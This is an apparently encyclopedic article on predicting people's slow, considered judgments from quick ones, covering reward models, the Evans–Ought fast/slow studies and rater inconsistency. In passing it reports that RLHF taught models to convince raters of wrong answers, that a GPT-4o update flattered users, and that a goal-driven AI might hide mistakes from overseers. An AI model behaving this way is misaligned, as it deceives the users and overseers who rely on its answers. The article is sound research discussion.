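# Predicting Considered Human Judgments from Quick Ones

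## What it means to predict a judgment nobody has time to make

Predicting considered judgments is a research problem in machine learning and AI safety. Researchers ask people to judge a question after a few seconds of thought, and ask some of them again after minutes, hours or days. They then train a model on the answers to estimate what a person would conclude after more thought than that person has given the question, or ever could. Interest in the problem comes mostly from AI training, which requires so many human judgments that developers can only collect quick ones.

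### How AI systems learn from ratings

The method in its modern form goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs without giving them a score to aim at. Contractors watched pairs of video clips of the program in action, each clip one or two seconds long, and picked the one they preferred. A separate neural network, the reward model, then learned to give each clip a score r that would account for those choices, on the assumption that a person prefers clip A to clip B with probability

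e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen, and if A leads by one point, it has a 73% chance. The program was trained using these scores, so the reward model's scores took the place of the contractors' judgments for the more than 99% of the program's behavior that no person rated. Chatbot developers use the same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with written answers instead of clips.

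The contractors spent three to five seconds on an average comparison. Christiano and his colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a contractor answered at random. Random mistakes do little harm because they cancel out over many ratings, but the reward model learns systematic errors, which many people share, as though they were part of what people want.

Human ratings are now one training signal among several. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also covers feedback from other AI systems, rubrics (written criteria against which a grader scores an answer) and automatic checks of mathematics and code. Developers have little need for slow human judgment when a program can check the answer. Human judgment still matters elsewhere, and some raters now spend much longer on it. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text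 Spans* (2025), annotators took about seven minutes (419 seconds) to rank two long responses. The 51 lawyers who graded legal work for *JudgmentBench* (2026) averaged just under five minutes per judgment. Experts who compared pieces of professional work for *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on economically valuable tasks, took over an hour per comparison. By contrast, clicking the thumbs-up button in a chat window takes a second, and these clicks supply far more data.

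### Why a quick rating and a slow one can differ

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, give the example of a student looking for video lectures. If a lecture is inaudible or off topic, the student's verdict after 30 seconds will match the verdict after a day. But a lecture can also look useful at first and be full of errors that the student would find only after hours of tracking down its sources. Evans and his colleagues count a judgment as fast if it takes roughly 30 seconds or less. Slow judgments may involve long reasoning, research, experiments and discussion with other people. The distinction depends on the time, tools and help available to the person, not on the kind of thinking, since a person can reason analytically for 20 seconds.

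A few minutes is often too little time to judge an answer correctly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. RLHF made the models no better at the tasks, but it made their answers more convincing. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a question-answering test and by 18.3% on a programming test. The experiment used models of the time and compared people's judgments with known correct answers. It did not measure what the same people would have said after a day's checking, though on questions of fact most of them would probably have caught at least some of the errors.

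*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison, of the same people at two different times. A browser extension prompted users to rate a chatbot conversation when it ended, and again when the extension detected a related event, such as the booking confirmation for a trip they had discussed. Over two weeks, eight participants produced 182 conversations and 71 follow-up ratings. Trust changed between the two ratings (p = 0.045), mostly downward. Participants said this was because they had checked outside sources or gone back over their options, not merely because time had passed. Their explanation fits the idea of a budget, though eight people are too few to establish how large the effect is in general.

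### Writing a judgment as a function of time

The notation comes from *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a talk that Owain Evans, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave at a machine learning workshop in 2017. In the talk, a person called Alice receives a question x and gives an answer h(x, t) after time t. The main example is Mitt Romney's 2012 claim that as governor of Massachusetts he had cut the state's government, not merely slowed its growth. Alice gives the probability that the claim is true, revises it as she spends more time, and gives her final answer after long research, for instance five days. The figures below, for this claim and three others, are illustrative.

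| Claim | 20 seconds | 60 seconds | 320 seconds | 540 seconds | Long research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney cut Massachusetts government | 50% | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Rubio skipped 18 defense votes | 50% | 55% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| The Keynesian response is right | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Obama will enforce Sharia law | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the last claim, Alice's fast judgment already matches her slow one, so five days of research would not change her answer. On Romney's claim, her early answers lean toward her slow judgment, with a small reversal between 320 and 540 seconds. On the Keynesian question, her answer after nine minutes is the same as her first, and nothing in her early answers suggests that she will end at 20%. A model could predict that change only from the content of the question or from other people's answers.

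Evans writes h*(x) for the judgment Alice reaches after about five days. Somebody could actually spend that long, so h(x, 5 days) describes this judgment well enough. We can then use h*(x) for the idealized verdict, which is what Alice would conclude about x with unlimited time to reflect, if there is such a conclusion.

The notation does not specify whose judgment is being predicted. Evans adds a second person, Bob, whose answers may help predict Alice's, but the target is still what Alice would say. People's judgments can differ even after considerable effort. In *GDPval*, experts who spent over an hour on a comparison agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

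### The price of a slow label

In machine learning, a label is the answer attached to a training example. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page by Ought, the research organization that worked with Evans, estimates that one slow judgment could take five hours of deliberation and research. A million such labels would take five million hours, or 2,500 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. A million fast judgments of 30 seconds each would take the same person a little over four years. *JudgmentBench* values the time of its commercially recruited lawyers at $125 an hour. At that rate, the slow labels would cost $625 million and the fast ones about $1 million. If each slow label took five full working days instead of five hours, one person would need 20,000 years to produce a million of them.

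The experiments of Christiano and colleagues each used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. A single five-hour label takes as much human time as the most demanding of those experiments did in total.

Slow judgments are scarce, and they are also hard to predict. Evans calls the task AI-complete, meaning that doing it fully would require an AI with general human ability, because slow judgments can draw on mathematics, experiments and moral deliberation. He proposes using fast judgments to help with both problems. During training they make up for the shortage of slow labels, so researchers collect a great many 20-second answers and fewer at each longer time budget. When the model is in use, it can start from a fresh fast judgment about the new question instead of working out the whole answer alone. Evans and colleagues compare human thinking to an "anytime" algorithm, which can be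 stopped at any moment and still returns a usable answer that tends to improve the longer it runs. They admit there are exceptions, since a person halfway through a long calculation may have no idea of the result.

### From approval to slow judgment

The idea of building an AI around slow judgments came from Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 work on preferences. He proposed an "approval-directed" agent, whereas most plans for autonomous AI give the system a goal and leave it to find the means. For each available action, the agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate it after long consideration, then takes the action with the highest estimate. The overseer does not have to rate every action, or even most of them, so the agent's behavior depends almost entirely on how well it predicts the ratings.

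Christiano's main argument for the design was that it should fail gently. A system pursuing a badly specified goal has a reason to hide the mistake from the people who might correct it. If an overseer rates actions carelessly, by contrast, the approval-directed agent merely behaves in a careless way, and the overseer will probably notice. The price is a ceiling on performance, because an approval-directed chess player makes the moves that its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano was also wary of asking for too much reflection. A few hours of thought at a desk is close to ordinary life, whereas a person who thought for a very long time might come out with quite different priorities. (He gave a formal definition of considered judgment, involving a few days' thought and an imaginary oracle, in Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*.)

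Evans turned the proposal into a contrast between two kinds of training. One trains an AI to choose the actions that people would approve of after slow judgment. The other trains it to optimize easily collected signals, such as quick human ratings, advertising revenue or a stock price. These signals are attractive because the data cost little and standard methods apply. They also correlate with slow judgments, so an AI trained on them may at first do well by the slower standard too, but Evans expects the signals and the slow judgments to diverge as optimization continues. He adds that developers will keep using the easily collected signals unless training on slow judgments is competitive, with similar speed in use, a training set of similar size and a training time that is not 20 times longer.

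OpenAI ran into something like this divergence when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, who spent significant time with each new model, reported that its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, found that the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and began to withdraw it within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But it had changed several things at once, and said only that the ratings had probably amplified the problem. The episode illustrates Evans's worry but doesn't show how far quick and slow approval had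 diverged.

### Three targets that are easy to confuse

A model of this kind could aim at the person's own slow judgment, at the truth or at the idealized verdict. Suppose that Romney's claim is false, but that Alice would misread a budget table during five days of research and settle on 30%. A model that outputs 0% would be correct about the claim but would fail to predict Alice's judgment. If the aim is to predict Alice, the model has to reproduce her mistakes too.

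Evans gives two reasons for predicting considered judgments rather than the truth. First, the judgments that matter most in the end depend on preferences, which are not true or false. Whether a lecture is useful to a student, for example, depends partly on that student's interests. Second, even on factual questions, the available "true" answers are often expert verdicts, some of which are wrong. Evans and his colleagues also collected fast and slow judgments of estimation puzzles and political claims for their 2018 report, and found that giving the correct answer with full confidence predicted people's slow judgments worse than always guessing 50%.

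*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) lists several reasons people may answer direct questions badly: they have biases, they lack specialist knowledge, and some questions take more computation than a human mind can manage. The idealized verdict, h*(x), is the answer a person would give if they had learned to avoid those biases, had all the world's knowledge at hand and could think for as long as necessary. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium, though it is unclear whether it is well defined for actual people. On questions of fact, we might hope that the idealized verdict matches the truth. On questions of value, the paper predicts that individuals and cultures would still disagree, so Alice's h*(x) may differ from Bob's.

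### Inside and outside the observed budgets

Suppose the top budget, meaning the longest time for which researchers have collected any judgments, is one day. Predicting what Alice would say after ten minutes, or after a full day, about a question she has not yet considered is interpolation, because the model has seen other judgments made with that much time. Predicting what she would say after a month is extrapolation. The question may be equally new to the model in both cases, but nothing in its training data shows what a month of thought does to people's opinions.

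Most of the evidence concerns interpolation. Evans and colleagues tested their models on slow judgments that people had made within minutes, and the training data included judgments made under the same time limits. But the main goal is extrapolation, because the judgments people would most like to have are those nobody has time to make. Success at interpolation guarantees little about extrapolation, as Alice's answers about Romney show. If the data stopped at 540 seconds, her last observed change would be from 20% to 25%, and a model that simply continued that trend would move away from her final answer of 0%.

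Ought wanted its predictors to be calibrated, so that claims they assign a 70% probability turn out true 70% of the time. It wanted them to stay calibrated in unfamiliar situations, where a system that recognizes its own uncertainty can ask a human for guidance. For interpolation, researchers can check calibration by holding back some of the slow judgments and comparing them with the predictions. To check a prediction about a month of thought, somebody has to think for a month. That month then becomes the longest thinking time in the data, and the next prediction of the same kind is interpolation. Researchers can't check predictions of h*(x) this way, because unlimited reflection never ends and Alice could never report her answer.

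## Collecting judgments at several time budgets

Many datasets record slow judgments, such as film reviews, referees' scores for academic papers and court verdicts. But when Evans and colleagues looked for data to train a predictor, they found no dataset that paired a slow judgment with the same person's fast judgment of the same question. Existing datasets also didn't record how long people had thought, such as whether a referee spent ten minutes or two hours on a review. Ought and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute therefore built their own dataset, first in a pilot with paid workers and then in a larger study with volunteers. They concluded that it was probably unsuitable for testing predictors, and much of their report explains what went wrong.

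### Estimation puzzles and political claims

Both rounds used the same two tasks. In Fermi comparisons, people judge whether one quantity is smaller than another without looking anything up. One question is whether the weight in pounds of $600 worth of quarters, multiplied by the area of Canada in square miles, is below 328 million. Few people could tell at a glance, but with a few minutes they can work out that $600 is 2,400 quarters, which at about a fifth of an ounce each weigh about 30 pounds. Canada covers nearly four million square miles, so the product is a little under 120 million and the answer is yes.

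In the other task, people judge whether a statement by an American politician or journalist is true, and they may search the web. The statements and their reference answers came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website. The researchers calculated the reference answers to the Fermi questions.

People answered with a probability, and the researchers scored it by squared error. If a claim is true and Alice gives it 80%, her squared error is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. If it is false, her error is 0.8² = 0.64. Someone who always answers 50% has an error of 0.25.

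| | Pilot | Main study (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 250 paid workers per task | Volunteers: 619 (Fermi), 594 (political) |
| Questions | 500 per task | 2,379 (Fermi), 1,769 (political) |
| Total time allowed, Fermi | 5, 20, 80 and 320 seconds | 15, 75 and 255 seconds |
| Total time allowed, political | 20, 60, 180 and 540 seconds | 30, 120 and 480 seconds |
| Judgments collected | 37,562 | 18,577 (Fermi), 7,974 (political) |
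| What the models had to predict | The reference answer | The same person's last judgment |

### The pilot

The team hired its pilot workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and turned away anyone who failed a standard reasoning test. Workers received a base payment plus a bonus that depended on their squared error. Each worker began with ten questions and could continue only if at least 70% of their answers so far were right, so the more accurate workers supplied more of the data.

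More time made the group more accurate. According to Evans, the average of the workers' five-second answers favored the correct answer on 59% of the Fermi questions, and the average of their last answers, given within 320 seconds, did so on 79%. On the political claims, the group's accuracy rose from 56% at 20 seconds to 65% at 540 seconds. Individual mistakes partly cancel out in these pooled answers, and individual workers gained less from the extra time. On the Fermi questions, only the most accurate fifth of the workers clearly improved, and on the political claims even they stopped improving after about 200 seconds.

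Confidence grew faster than accuracy as workers had more time. In the first five seconds of a Fermi question, they mostly answered 50%, but by the end they mostly answered 0% or 100%. On the political claims, the average squared error rose with time. Overconfidence can cause such a rise. Someone who is right 65% of the time and always states 65% confidence has an average squared error of 0.23. If the same person states 90% confidence, the error is 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. A model trained to match such judgments would learn the overconfidence too.

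The pilot also counted changes of mind, meaning answers that crossed the 50% line from one period to the next. On political claims, workers changed their minds 12% of the time in the second period, 11% in the third and 5% in the fourth. The Fermi figures were 13%, 13% and 6%. The last period was by far the longest, but few workers used all the time they had. The drop may therefore mean only that many had stopped working on the question, not that opinions were settling.

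### The main study

For the main study, the researchers switched to volunteers, recruited through social media from people interested in improving their probability judgments. They had not found a payment scheme that got Mechanical Turk workers to make an honest effort instead of answering 50% throughout or looking up the Fermi answers.

The researchers also changed what the models had to predict. In the pilot, it was the reference answer, which for a political claim was the fact-checkers' verdict, so the pilot tested whether quick guesses contain information about the truth. Only the main study tested whether a model can predict what a particular person will say after more thought, which meant up to 255 seconds for a Fermi question and up to 480 seconds for a political claim. People could finish early, so some of the judgments the researchers labeled slow took less than 30 seconds.

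The volunteers produced sparse data. Half of them answered five or fewer questions on each task. About a third of the judgments were slow, or roughly 2.6 per Fermi question and 1.5 per political claim.

The researchers held back some of the slow judgments to test the models on. To imitate a project that can afford few slow labels, they also trained the models on reduced versions of the data. In one version, 10% of the question-user pairs (one person's answers to one question) kept their slow judgment, and in the other only 3% did. They compared several methods:

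- Two standard forms of collaborative filtering, the technique behind film recommendations, predicted a person's answer from the answers of people who had judged other questions similarly. The table calls them nearest neighbors and matrix factorization.
- Two neural networks learned a numerical profile of each person and each question. One of them could only predict changes that followed a straight line over time.
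- A hierarchical regression pooled everyone's judgments of a question and fitted a trend to them. It ignored who had given each judgment and what the question said.

Three more rows are baselines. The first always predicts 50%. The second predicts that every person will give the correct answer with full confidence. The third also uses the correct answer, but predicts the average probability that people gave to true statements if the statement is true, or to false statements if it is false. All the figures are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

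| Method | Fermi, all slow labels | Fermi, 10% | Fermi, 3% | Political, all slow labels | Political, 10% | Political, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Neural network, straight-line | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
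| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Truth, full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Truth, average confidence | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

With all the slow labels, the regression had the lowest error of the trained models on both tasks. Its error was 29% lower than that of a constant 50% guess on the Fermi questions (0.098 against 0.138), but only 10% lower on the political claims (0.123 against 0.137). The square root of the error gives a typical miss on a Fermi question of 31 percentage points for the regression and 37 for the constant guess.

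The results with few slow labels are more encouraging. When only 3% of the pairs kept their slow labels, the regression's error was 0.114 on the Fermi questions and 0.127 on the political claims. It kept 60% of its advantage over the constant guess on one task and about 70% on the other. This supports the idea of supplementing a small number of slow labels with many fast ones, although the advantage was modest even with all the slow labels.

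The table provides only limited evidence about the value of fast judgments. For every judgment in the test set, the researchers removed the same person's middle judgment of that question from the training data, and they removed the fast one 80% of the time. The models therefore usually had to predict Alice's slow answer without seeing her fast answer to the same question. The errors mostly measure how well other people's answers predict hers. They don't establish how much a model gains from a fresh 15-second guess by Alice, which was the main attraction of the proposal.

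### Why the correct answer was a poor prediction

A model that predicted the truth with full confidence had an error of 0.216 on the Fermi questions and 0.242 on the political claims. This was far worse than the constant guess because people were rarely certain and often wrong. Suppose a claim is true and Alice gives it a 60% probability. A prediction of 100% has an error of 0.16, whereas a prediction of 50% has an error of only 0.01. The confident prediction is closer to Alice's answer only if she gives the correct side more than 75%.

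Squared error is the same in both directions, so 0.216 and 0.242 are also the errors of the volunteers' slow judgments measured against the reference answers. With up to eight minutes and a search engine, the volunteers scored 0.242 on the political claims, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

From these figures we can work out how far the average judgment leaned toward the truth. Let d be the distance of a judgment from 50% in the direction of the correct answer, and negative if the judgment leans the wrong way. Its squared error against the truth is

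(0.5 − d)² = 0.25 − d + d².

The average of d² is the error of the constant guess, which is 0.138 on the Fermi questions. The average of d is therefore 0.25 + 0.138 − 0.216 = 0.172, so the average slow judgment gave the correct answer a probability of about 67%. The same calculation gives about 65% for the political claims.

Knowing the correct answers did help predict people's judgments once the prediction allowed for their doubts and mistakes. The baseline that combined the correct answer with people's average confidence had an error of 0.112 on the political claims, lower than any trained model's. Evans and colleagues concluded that a model able to work out the correct answers would also predict people better. The language models they tried in 2018 overfitted the small dataset, meaning that they learned its chance patterns. Current models can already do the arithmetic and assess many of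 the claims.

### What the researchers thought went wrong

Evans and colleagues were mainly disappointed that fast and slow judgments were too similar. The slow ones were more accurate on average, but by less than the team had hoped. Many people started near 50% and moved toward one side, while those who started confident rarely moved. The team recommends tasks that need more thought and research, where each bit of extra work improves the answer a little. If people expect extra work not to help, they will avoid it unless they are paid well.

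Noise also hid differences between people. The researchers ranked users by their accuracy on a random half of the data and checked the ranking on the other half. They could not rule out that the best two-thirds of the users were all equally skilled. Collaborative filtering depends on finding people who resemble one another, so it had little information to use. This helps explain why a regression that ignored users' identities did as well as any other method. The remedies are more answers per person, practice questions and less ambiguous wording.

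The answers carried little information. Users chose from 20 probability levels, and they gave 95% to 100% on many easy questions and 50% to 55% on many hard ones. A numerical estimate, a choice among many categories or a written review would give a model more information but would be harder to predict. Questions without a correct answer might also help. The team had tried one such task, in which researchers judged how useful a machine learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

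Finally, there were fewer than 2,500 questions per task, too few for a model to learn from the wording which questions people find hard. A model that cannot use the wording has to rely on other people's answers, so it cannot make predictions about a question that nobody has judged yet. Evans and colleagues suggest collecting far more questions, perhaps millions, mostly with fast judgments only. A team doing this would also have to decide how to divide its money between fast and slow labels. It could build on the data, the models and the script for generating new Fermi questions that Ought has published.

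### Choosing the budgets

Allowing more time may not solve the first problem, because people may not use it. Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, compared ways of making people think less or more. They assigned 3,667 people to 18 conditions and gave them five trick questions, including the well-known one about the price of a bat and a ball. A five-second limit lowered scores by 0.46 standard deviations compared with no limit. Forcing people to wait 10 or 20 seconds before answering made no measurable difference. People with no limit apparently already took about as much time as they could use on these questions. A longer budget is more likely to change answers if people can use it to do something further, such as check sources or consult a colleague.

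Very short budgets are hard to enforce. Only 30% of the answers under the five-second limit arrived in time, and the median answer took seven seconds. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* also notes that there is no agreed point below which people cannot deliberate. One of its experiments used a 6-second deadline, and the next used a 5.5-second deadline with a harder memory task to occupy people's minds.

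For these reasons, a dataset should record both the time allowed and the time used. If Alice has eight minutes and stops after 20 seconds, she probably feels sure or has lost interest. Bob, whose time runs out after 20 seconds, may have been in the middle of a calculation. A model given only the time used would treat their answers as the same kind of evidence.

### Asking the same person twice

Researchers can collect a fast and a slow judgment from the same person, or fast judgments from one group and slow ones from another. Separate groups show how the average answer changes with time, but not how any one person's answer changes. Since the goal is to predict a person's own slow judgment, at least some people have to answer twice. This risks anchoring, because people may stick to their first answer even if they would have reached a different one by thinking for the full time from the start.

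Psychologists have studied such repeated answers in two-response experiments. *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) asked people for an immediate answer to a reasoning problem and then gave them unlimited time for a final one. In one type of problem, a person drawn at random from 995 engineers and 5 boxers is described only as strong. The stereotype suggests a boxer, but the numbers make an engineer far more likely. The other type asked whether a conclusion follows logically, in cases where its plausibility could suggest the wrong answer.

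Two of the four experiments imposed a three-second deadline to keep the first answer intuitive. The researchers chose this limit because other people had taken just under three seconds to simply read a problem and click on an answer. Two experiments also made participants memorize a pattern of dots while they gave their first answer.

Few people changed their answers. On the problems with a misleading cue, Bago and De Neys found a change in about 13% of trials with the group problems and 10% with the logic problems. When the final answer was correct, the first had usually been correct already, in 75% of cases for the group problems and 88% for the logic problems. People who did change had been less confident in their first answer and took longer over the second, so it is worth asking for confidence along with every fast judgment. (When the answer is itself a probability, it already includes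 some of this information.)

These results could mean that more thought rarely changes people's conclusions on such problems, or that giving a first answer anchors them to it. Final accuracy was 40% on the group problems and 48% on the logic problems, similar to the accuracy in earlier studies that asked only once. This is evidence against strong anchoring, though comparisons across studies are imprecise.

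Isler and Yilmaz offer a closer comparison, because some of their participants answered twice, first under a deadline, and others answered once without a limit. The second answers were clearly better than the first, but no better than those of the untimed group. The deadline had made the first answers worse, and later reflection only brought people back to their usual level. Without the untimed group, reflection would have seemed to raise people above that level.

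The same experiment may also show anchoring. People who had to explain their answers in writing scored 0.19 standard deviations above the untimed groups if they answered only once, but the advantage was 0.01 if they had first given a rushed answer. With about 200 people in each group, this gap could be due to chance.

Evans and colleagues could not check for anchoring, because everyone who gave a slow judgment had given a fast one minutes earlier. Their volunteers could also leave the earlier answer unchanged, so some of the similarity between fast and slow judgments may come from the procedure. A new study could randomly assign some participants to give only the slow judgment. If their answers matched the slow judgments of those who had answered twice, anchoring would be a minor concern. The study could also hide the first answer, which Isler and Yilmaz displayed on the second screen.

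The method can also be applied to arguments, not just puzzles with a right answer. In *Reasoning about climate change*, participants rated arguments from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement), once immediately and again after reflection. A scale like this also addresses the complaint that probabilities of true-or-false claims carry too little information.

### Pay and effort

The pilot's bonus had a sound basis. If Alice believes that a claim has probability p and reports r, her expected squared error is

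p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²,

which is smallest when r = p. She therefore earns most by reporting what she believes. But the bonus gives her only a limited reason to form a better belief. An answer of 50% costs no effort and has an error of exactly 0.25. If five minutes of research would let her reach a well-founded 80%, her expected error would fall to 0.16, and she has to decide whether the extra bonus is worth five minutes. With many short questions and small payments, it may well not be.

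Payment for correct answers has had small effects elsewhere too. When Isler and Yilmaz paid £0.20 for each correct answer, scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Paying for correctness also requires a reference answer, which doesn't exist for questions of value. Even where one exists, payment can distort judgments, because a worker who earns more by agreeing with PolitiFact has a reason to guess its verdict even when they think it is wrong. This did little harm in the pilot, whose target was the reference answer, but it would matter in a study meant to record people's own conclusions.

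Training had larger effects than money in the experiment by Isler and Yilmaz. A short lesson on three common reasoning errors raised scores by 0.31 standard deviations, and a longer version with explanations and a written summary raised them by 0.58. This training is a form of help, so it belongs in the description of the budget. If only some people receive it before their slow judgments, the two groups have different budgets even if they have the same amount of time.

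### Recording the steps

Evans and colleagues also suggest recording how people reach their answers, by having them write out their reasoning or logging their web searches. Evans wanted these records because he hoped eventually to predict slow judgments without any fast judgment of the new question, which a model could do only with examples of how people deliberate. The records would also show whether a person who took eight minutes spent them working.

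Writing out reasons takes time and may change the judgment. In the two-response conditions of Isler and Yilmaz, the median time for a final answer was 14 seconds without a written explanation and 41 seconds with one. The small improvement among people who explained their only answer suggests that explaining makes people think harder. Logging people's searches interferes less but misses what they work out in their heads. If only part of the sample writes explanations, researchers can measure how explaining affects judgments and still have some explanations to study.

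### When ratings change without further thought

Budgets of minutes fit into one session, but budgets of days need more than one. When the fast and slow judgments are made on different days, part of the difference between them may come from something other than additional thinking.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) measured how much ratings change on their own. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas on two occasions, a median of 23 days apart. Most of the ideas came from an AI system, but one human-written idea appeared both times, and the researchers did not know it would be repeated. Agreement between a person's two overall ratings of that idea was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings.

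The spread was considerable. On the scale from 0 to 10, the standard error of a single rating was 1.585 points. The difference between two ratings contains the error of both, so a change in one person's rating has to exceed

1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

before we can be 95% confident that it is more than noise. If Alice rates an idea 4 today and 7 after a week's reflection, her change alone is no evidence that the reflection did anything. Noise also limits how well any predictor can appear to do. Even a perfect model of Alice's settled opinion would miss her individual ratings by about 1.6 points.

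Zhang and colleagues describe the changes as drift, meaning that people's standards shift over time, but their evidence for a shared shift is weak. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, which is compatible with no change (p = 0.121), and the importance people attached to originality, clarity and other qualities stayed about the same. These results fit random variation as well as they fit drift. After the researchers tuned an AI system to the first ratings, its new selection of ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, but this gain vanished when they subtracted the change in the repeated idea. Because that change was itself uncertain, the experiment doesn't show whether the tuning worked. Studies like this need repeated items, since without one the 0.29 points would have looked like an improvement.

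Some ratings may not reflect any settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two public collections of ratings used in AI alignment research. In one of them, PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person rated the same chatbot exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart out of 100. One person gave a simple exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of the cases as non-attitudes, where the content gave people no basis for a preference and they gave a number because the task required one. They classified another 32% as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant at the time. For example, one person rated a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it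 seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

These percentages cover only ratings that were already inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of all ratings are empty. The classification is also partly a matter of judgment. The other collection, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how common the problem is. When a person rated the harmfulness of two requests that had the same meaning but different wording, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

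Removing inconsistent raters can change the result. In PluriHarms, it reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases ratings toward leniency. Part of the difference may simply come from raters who give nearly everything 100, which makes them both consistent and very strict. It is still unknown whether filtering improves models trained on such ratings.

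For a study of time budgets, it makes more sense to keep these people and measure their inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even a small set of repeated items is informative, and a new study could include some at every budget. Suppose Alice's 20-second ratings of the same answer differ by 30 points from one week to the next, while her one-hour ratings differ by 5. Then longer thought is making her judgment more stable, which gives a model a more consistent rating to predict. If her one-hour ratings also differ by 30 points, collecting more of them will not help a model predict the next one better.

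## Fitting a predictor and dividing the labelling money

Suppose researchers have 20-second answers to thousands of questions and one-hour answers to a few hundred of them. They need a way to estimate the slow answer from the fast one. The simplest method adjusts the fast numerical answer without using the question's content. Others also use that content, the time the person took to answer, or what a language model has learned about the subject.

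### Stretching the log-odds

People often grow more confident as they think, so we could predict Alice's slow answer by moving her fast one further from 50%. If she gives a claim the probability p, her odds are p/(1 − p), and the logarithm of this ratio is her log-odds. Multiplying the log-odds by a factor a gives the prediction

q = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a).

With a = 1.6, a fast answer of 70% becomes 79.5%, 90% becomes 97% and 20% becomes 10%. Researchers have only one number to fit, so a few dozen pairs of fast and slow answers may be enough.

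The drawback is that a fast 50% stays at 50% whatever the factor a, as *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* points out. Alice's answer to the Keynesian question went from 50% to 20%, and no value of a would have predicted that. Such cases are common. In the pilot by Evans and colleagues, workers mostly answered 50% in the first five seconds of a Fermi question. Adding a constant to the log-odds would move these answers, but all in the same direction.

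Forecasting researchers mostly apply stretching, which they call extremizing, to the average of many people's probabilities. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron et al., 2014) explains why such averages tend to be too close to 50%. One reason is that the probability scale has ends, so someone whose real opinion is 95% can err much further downward than upward, and random errors pull the average toward the middle. The other is that each person stays closer to 50% to allow for information they lack, even if others in the group have it.

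*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates the second reason with a coin whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. An expert who has seen it land heads once should give the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. If two experts have seen different flips, both heads, their combined evidence gives a 3/4 chance. Their average is still 2/3, which must be stretched by a factor of 1.585 to reach 3/4. But if both experts saw the same flip, 2/3 is already correct and shouldn't be stretched. In practice, it is rarely known how much experts' information overlaps. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves that if a group's members differ in how much they know, a small push away from 50% is more likely to improve their average than to worsen it.

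These arguments don't justify stretching one person's answer. Suppose Alice has seen one head and is about to see a second flip. Her answer will rise to 3/4 if it lands heads, which has a probability of 2/3, and fall to 1/2 if it lands tails. Her later answers average 2/3, the same as her current one, so a stretched prediction would be worse. Stretching helps only if Alice's fast answers are too close to 50% by her own later standard. Researchers can check this by fitting a to her fast and slow answers. A value below 1 would mean that she tends to move toward 50%.

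Stretching from 50% may also be wrong. *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (Ortega and Stocker, 2016) found that people given less time to solve puzzles fell back on choices they had learned earlier. If fast judgments work the same way, Alice's fast answer combines a habitual answer with a little evidence about the specific question. Say she usually gives politicians' boasts 30% but gives this one 50%. Her log-odds are 0.85 higher than usual, and stretching that difference by 1.6 gives a prediction of 62%. Because fast answers are cheap, researchers can collect enough of them to estimate her habitual answer.

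### Scaling the fast answer and adding a correction

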